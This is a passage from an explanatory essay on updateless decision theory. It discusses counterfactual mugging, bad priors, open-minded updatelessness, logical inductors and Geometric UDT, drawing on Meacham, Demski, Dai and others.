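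Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne discuss a case that is harder for her to dismiss. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one by one, ever faster, finishing within two minutes. If she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10. One more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so she gains by taking each piece, whatever she does with the others. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and almost 1 if she had stopped after a hundred.

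Taking every piece is a multiselves equilibrium, but stopping after a hundred is not, because the next self would gain by taking one more. Eve has no best policy, since she can always do better than any finite number of pieces by taking another, so the theorem that a best policy is an equilibrium doesn't help her.

Arntzenius and his co-authors answer that Eve would stop in time if she could bind herself, so her loss doesn't count against her decision rule. Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself has more options and therefore faces a different problem. Her success in that problem wouldn't excuse her loss in the original one. The loss would be excusable if no rule could prevent it when Eve can't bind herself, but some rules can.

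One of them is what Meacham calls cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy *s* assigns an act to every decision problem, which consists of the agent's current credences (her degrees of belief), her utilities and the available acts. The value of a strategy is

$$\sum_{w} c_0(w:s)\,u_0(w),$$

where *w* ranges over possible worlds, *u*₀ is her initial utility function, and *c*₀(*w* : *s*) is the initial probability of *w* if she follows *s*, which has an evidential and a causal version. She performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present problem. If there is no best strategy, as in Eve's case, one that comes close enough will do. The rule closely resembles UDT 1.1, which Dai described in the same year. It also fixes the initial utilities, so the student with a present bias would do her work. Meacham gives another version that uses current utilities, under which she wouldn't.

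Eve's case supports such a rule better than counterfactual mugging does. Her choices actually leave her worse off, whereas someone who refuses to pay Omega on heads keeps her $10. A defender of updating might therefore accept Meacham's verdict on the apple and still refuse to pay Omega.

Another reply is that updateful agents sometimes pay to stay ignorant. In an example of Arntzenius's that Meacham retells, the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox in each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. If she follows EDT, she bets on the Red Sox whichever prediction she hears, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and rather lose $1 than $2. She therefore expects to lose $0.70 a game. If she wore earplugs to block out the prediction, she would bet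 on the Yankees and expect to gain $0.70, so she would pay up to $1.40 a game for them.

An updateless agent hears the prediction and still bets on the Yankees. An updateful CDT agent does too, so the example counts against combining updating with EDT rather than against updating in general. The EDT agent can also say that earplugs are just another way of binding herself.

A different defence appeals to what the agent cares about. In a comment on *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski says that probabilities in UDT feel more like a "caring measure" of how much the agent cares about each branch. Someone who still cares about the tails branch after seeing heads has an obvious reason to pay. But someone who cares only about what actually happens lacks that reason, and insisting that she must care about both branches assumes the conclusion.

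Opponents of acting on the earlier prior can also beg the question. Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences instead of her current ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility after updating, they are assuming that standard decision theory is correct. He would judge the rules by how well their verdicts fit our intuitions, and he admits that some verdicts of his own rule are awkward. Under his rule, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar should go there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she believes she will probably drink.

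Meacham also asks which credences count as initial. An agent's actual first credences seem an arbitrary choice, so he prefers the ones she ought to have with no evidence.

### A confident mistake

Suppose an agent's upbringing has left it 90% sure that a certain patron exists. If he does, he gives the agent $20 in every week in which it would have paid a collector $10 had he not existed. If he does not exist, a collector comes every week, asks for $10 and keeps it. One day the collector arrives. The agent now knows that there is no patron, and the collector even shows it documents that prove this. But under the prior, a policy of paying is worth

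$$0.9\times 20-0.1\times 10=17$$

dollars a week, so an updateless agent pays, and loses $520 a year for as long as the collector keeps coming. No further evidence can stop it. Anyone who had investigated such stories might have given the patron a probability of one in a thousand, which would make the policy worth −$9.97 a week.

The mistaken prior does this damage only because the patron rewards what the agent does in a world without him. Suppose instead that a real patron would send the collector and return $20 for each $10 paid, and that only a fraudulent collector would have documents proving there was no patron. The agent could then adopt the policy "pay until I see such documents, then stop". It would lose no money by this policy if the patron existed, so an updateless agent would stop as promptly as an updateful one.

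The original case has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, with the patron's existence in place of the coin. Someone who would pay Omega but not the collector could say that the coin was fair, while 0.9 was a bad estimate. But an agent that only maximises expected utility under its prior treats the two probabilities alike. Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, argues that when we apply UDT to a problem, we assume that the prior describes the situation correctly. He would call a toss fair if it naturally belongs to a series in which heads come up about half the time and he can find no pattern to exploit, but the 0.9 probability that the patron exists has no such support.

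A better fixed prior reduces the danger but does not remove it. If the patron has probability *p*, he outweighs the collector whenever his weekly gift exceeds 10(1 − *p*)/*p* dollars, which is about $10 million when *p* is one in a million. A prior that gave zero probability to all such patrons would avoid this trap, but the agent could then never learn that it had met a real one. An agent that has to find out what world it is in needs a broad prior, which will give some probability to strange rewards. Limiting how good any outcome can be would reduce the influence of these rewards on the agent's decisions.

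Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance of being born in Lizard World, where the lizards reward anyone whose policy is updateful. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent born on Earth refuses to pay Omega, as it might to get No-mega's prize.

Dai replied in the comments that updating doesn't fix bad priors either. A Bayesian who is convinced that God rewards people after death for not eating apples will never eat one. Demski answered that an updateful agent at least has ways to correct itself. Evidence can lower the probability of such a God, and a teacher can correct the agent's estimates of what its acts are worth. Neither changes the prior probability of Lizard World, which is the only probability of that world that the updateless agent uses. Dai still thought the problem was mainly the philosophical question of what our priors should be.

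### Acting on old beliefs, but not the oldest

In Demski's main example, Omega returns every week and asks for $100 because of the same coin toss. If the toss had gone the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week the agent would have paid. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 a week under the prior, so UDT pays forever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they have given up $10,000. Dai was content with UDT's answer, and another commenter saw little difference between this case and a single mugging with a recurring payment.

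Demski considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning. At each time *t*, the agent applies UDT using the beliefs it would have had after updating up to some earlier time *f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) grows without limit. The agent therefore eventually takes every fact into account, perhaps after a long delay. For instance, it could always act on its beliefs from a year ago.

| Situation | Fully updateless | Acts on year-old beliefs | Updateful |
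|---|---|---|---|
| Omega tosses a new coin every week | pays every time | pays every time | refuses |
| Omega keeps using the same coin | pays forever | pays for a year | refuses |
| the collector keeps calling | pays forever | pays for a year | refuses |

The delay limits the collector's takings to $520, and the agent still pays Omega when the coin is new. But the agent is no longer stable. Before the first toss, it can foresee that it will stop paying after a year, and it would pay to prevent this because each later payment is worth $4,950 under its prior. The condition also doesn't determine how long the delay should be. An agent with no delay satisfies it too, and that agent is updateful.

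The tiling theorems of Demski and colleagues don't help here, because they use the agent's own prior to evaluate modifications. An agent that believed in the patron could satisfy the theorems and be content to keep paying the collector.

Demski's case for changing the prior rests on the fact that one can trust beliefs without knowing what they are. Alice may think Bob's probabilities are more accurate than hers because he has more information. She may likewise expect to reach a better view of which prior to use, and want her later self to act on it. Martín Soto objected in the comments that an agent can't tell in general which updates are safe, since someone might punish it for any of them, including an update about which prior it endorses. The agent can pay Omega in some weeks and refuse in others, but for each offer it must still choose between the benefits of learning and the benefits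 of keeping to its plan.

### Beliefs about mathematics

Omega could use a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose it asks for $10 because the trillionth digit of pi is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $100, provided it had predicted that the agent would pay on "even". An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives each answer a probability of one half, so paying seems worth $45. But the digit was never a matter of chance, and the agent could have ruled out one of the answers by thinking longer.

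Logical uncertainty makes it unclear which earlier self an agent should defer to. A reasoner that has barely started calculating might also give a probability of one half to the claim that 7 × 8 = 56, but few people would want it to pay Omega later because of that. Its earliest beliefs about mathematics are nearly arbitrary, yet once it has finished calculating, it knows the answer and sees no reason to pay. An agent could avoid having to choose an earlier self by updating on everything it calculates but not on what it observes. However, it would then refuse to pay over the digit of pi.

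In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposes a way to use an intermediate stage. His agent contains a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. The inductor works like a betting market in which programs trade on the statements and the prices serve as probabilities. No trader with limited computing power can exploit the prices forever.

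The agent first runs the inductor for a short time and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy. The policy specifies how to act on the probabilities the inductor will reach after a much longer run. If the short run is too short to determine the digit of pi, the agent chooses a policy of paying, and keeps to it when the long run reveals that the digit is even. The method also suits an agent facing a weaker predictor in Newcomb's problem. The agent could work out what the predictor has done and take both boxes. But if the predictor has enough time to reproduce the short run, it can foresee the policy, so the agent does best with a policy of taking one box.

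Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because he has no principled way to decide how long the short run should last. The agent already knows the digit if the run is too long, and chooses its policy using wild beliefs if it is too short. The method also locks the agent into a policy, whereas he would like an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use.

He is fairly sure that it fails in a problem called Troll Bridge, though he had not checked the proof in detail. The agent occasionally experiments by choosing an option at random, to learn what its options are worth. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as an experiment, but not otherwise. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the statement "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. By Löb's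 theorem, the agent can therefore prove the statement, and it refuses to cross a bridge that would have been safe. A shorter first run only postpones this, because the run has to get longer over time for the agent's beliefs to improve, and the agent eventually finds the proof.

### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

A prior can also be bad because it omits a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider an agent, Alice, who plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first but foresees how she will respond. She gets 0 if it swerves and she goes straight, −1 if it goes straight and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Her policy is always to go straight, because she expects the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Instead, it goes straight. It then occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and go straight whatever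 her policy is.

An open-minded agent asks what prior she should have had at the outset if she had thought of crazy predictors, and follows the policy that is best under that prior, without conditioning on what the predictor did. If she should have given crazy predictors a probability of ½, going straight has an expected value of −5 and swerving has an expected value of −1, so she swerves. She would do the same for any probability above 1/10.

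A normal predictor can exploit this by going straight to make her think of crazy predictors. She then swerves and gets −1 instead of 0. She could protect herself by keeping her old policy whenever a change would let others exploit her, but she would then crash into every crazy predictor, and her expected payoff would be −5 under the prior she now endorses. Macé and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot always be both ex ante optimal and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they would rather accept the exploitation.

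Becoming aware of new possibilities would not help the agent that pays the collector, because it had considered a world without a patron from the start. One of the originators of open-minded updatelessness wrote in a comment on *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that they also meant to allow changes to the prior through philosophical reflection. If the agent realized that its 0.9 reflected only its upbringing, it could replace the number and stop paying. But Macé and colleagues take the principles for setting a prior as an input to their theory, so this fix depends on the agent having good principles. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* uses the name more broadly, for any attempt to let some probabilities change without fully updating on the evidence.

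### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* makes one such attempt, for a machine that has to learn what people value. The machine's designers think people value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If only the actual world counts, the best policy is to find out which one people value and make it, which is worth 95 on average. In that case, UDT behaves as though it had updated.

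Now suppose that, under each hypothesis about what people value, they value it as much in the world that might have been as in the actual one. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbours".

| Policy | Value if rainbows matter | Value if puppies matter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| rainbows in both worlds | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| puppies in both worlds | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| whichever people value in that world | 100 | 90 | 95 |

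A machine running UDT now makes rainbows in both worlds. If people value puppies, it ignores overwhelming evidence that they do, just as the other agent ignored the collector's documents.

Geometric UDT treats the choice as a bargain between the hypotheses. If they cannot agree, the machine follows the updateful policy in the last row. Otherwise it chooses the policy with the largest product of gains over that fallback,

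$$\prod_i\,[\,U_i(\pi)-U_i(\pi_0)\,],$$

where *U<sub>i</sub>* is the expected utility according to hypothesis *i* and π₀ is the fallback. It should consider only policies that leave no hypothesis worse off, because, as a commenter noticed, two losses also multiply to a positive number. In the example, rainbows can't gain without a loss to puppies, or the reverse, so the machine has no reason to depart from the updateful policy.

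This policy is worth 95 under the machine's actual prior, 5 less than the best one. A commenter thought that making only rainbows was correct, since they are easier to make and what happens in either world matters equally under both hypotheses. Demski agreed for a machine whose equal weights represent what people want. If the weights represent uncertainty about what people want, he would rather guarantee that each hypothesis does at least as well as it would under updating. The method also works poorly if two hypotheses have exactly opposite values. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so the product can never rise above zero, even if a third hypothesis could gain a great deal without a loss to either.

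Whether such an agent pays Omega depends on what counts as a hypothesis. If "heads" and "tails" bargain as separate hypotheses, the agent refuses, because paying only loses money under "heads". If "Omega tosses a fair coin" is one hypothesis, the agent pays, because paying gains $45 in expectation. An agent could pay Omega and turn the collector away if its hypotheses differed in what the world is like, not in how chance events turn out. But its designer would have to decide which uncertainties are about chance and which are about what the world is like.

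The fallback matters too. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski supposes that each branch starts with $500 and that Omega returns up to five times to ask for $100 on the same coin. If the agent pays *k* times, the product of the two branches' final wealth is

$$(500+10{,}000k)(500-100k),$$

which is highest at *k* = 2, so the agent pays twice and then stops. This assumes that both branches get nothing if they fail to agree. If each can instead fall back on the $500 it would keep by updating, the branch that has to pay refuses every time.

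### Dai's later doubts

In 2023 Dai wrote that the thinking behind UDT had shown decision theory to be more deeply puzzling than anyone had realised, and that he wasn't sure UDT was even on the right track. One problem he listed was that people seem to have indexical values, meaning they care about themselves in particular.

Suppose a machine will copy a woman overnight, and in the morning the original can pay $10 to give the copy $100. In the evening she has no reason to favour either person who will wake up, so she wants the original to pay. In the morning the original knows which one she is, cares more about her own money, and refuses. Her evening prior was not mistaken, and the copy would really have received the $100. UDT avoids the conflict by assuming a utility function that ranks whole courses of events and gives no special weight to whichever person the agent turns out to be. Someone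 who does give herself special weight can disagree with her earlier self even if they share a prior.
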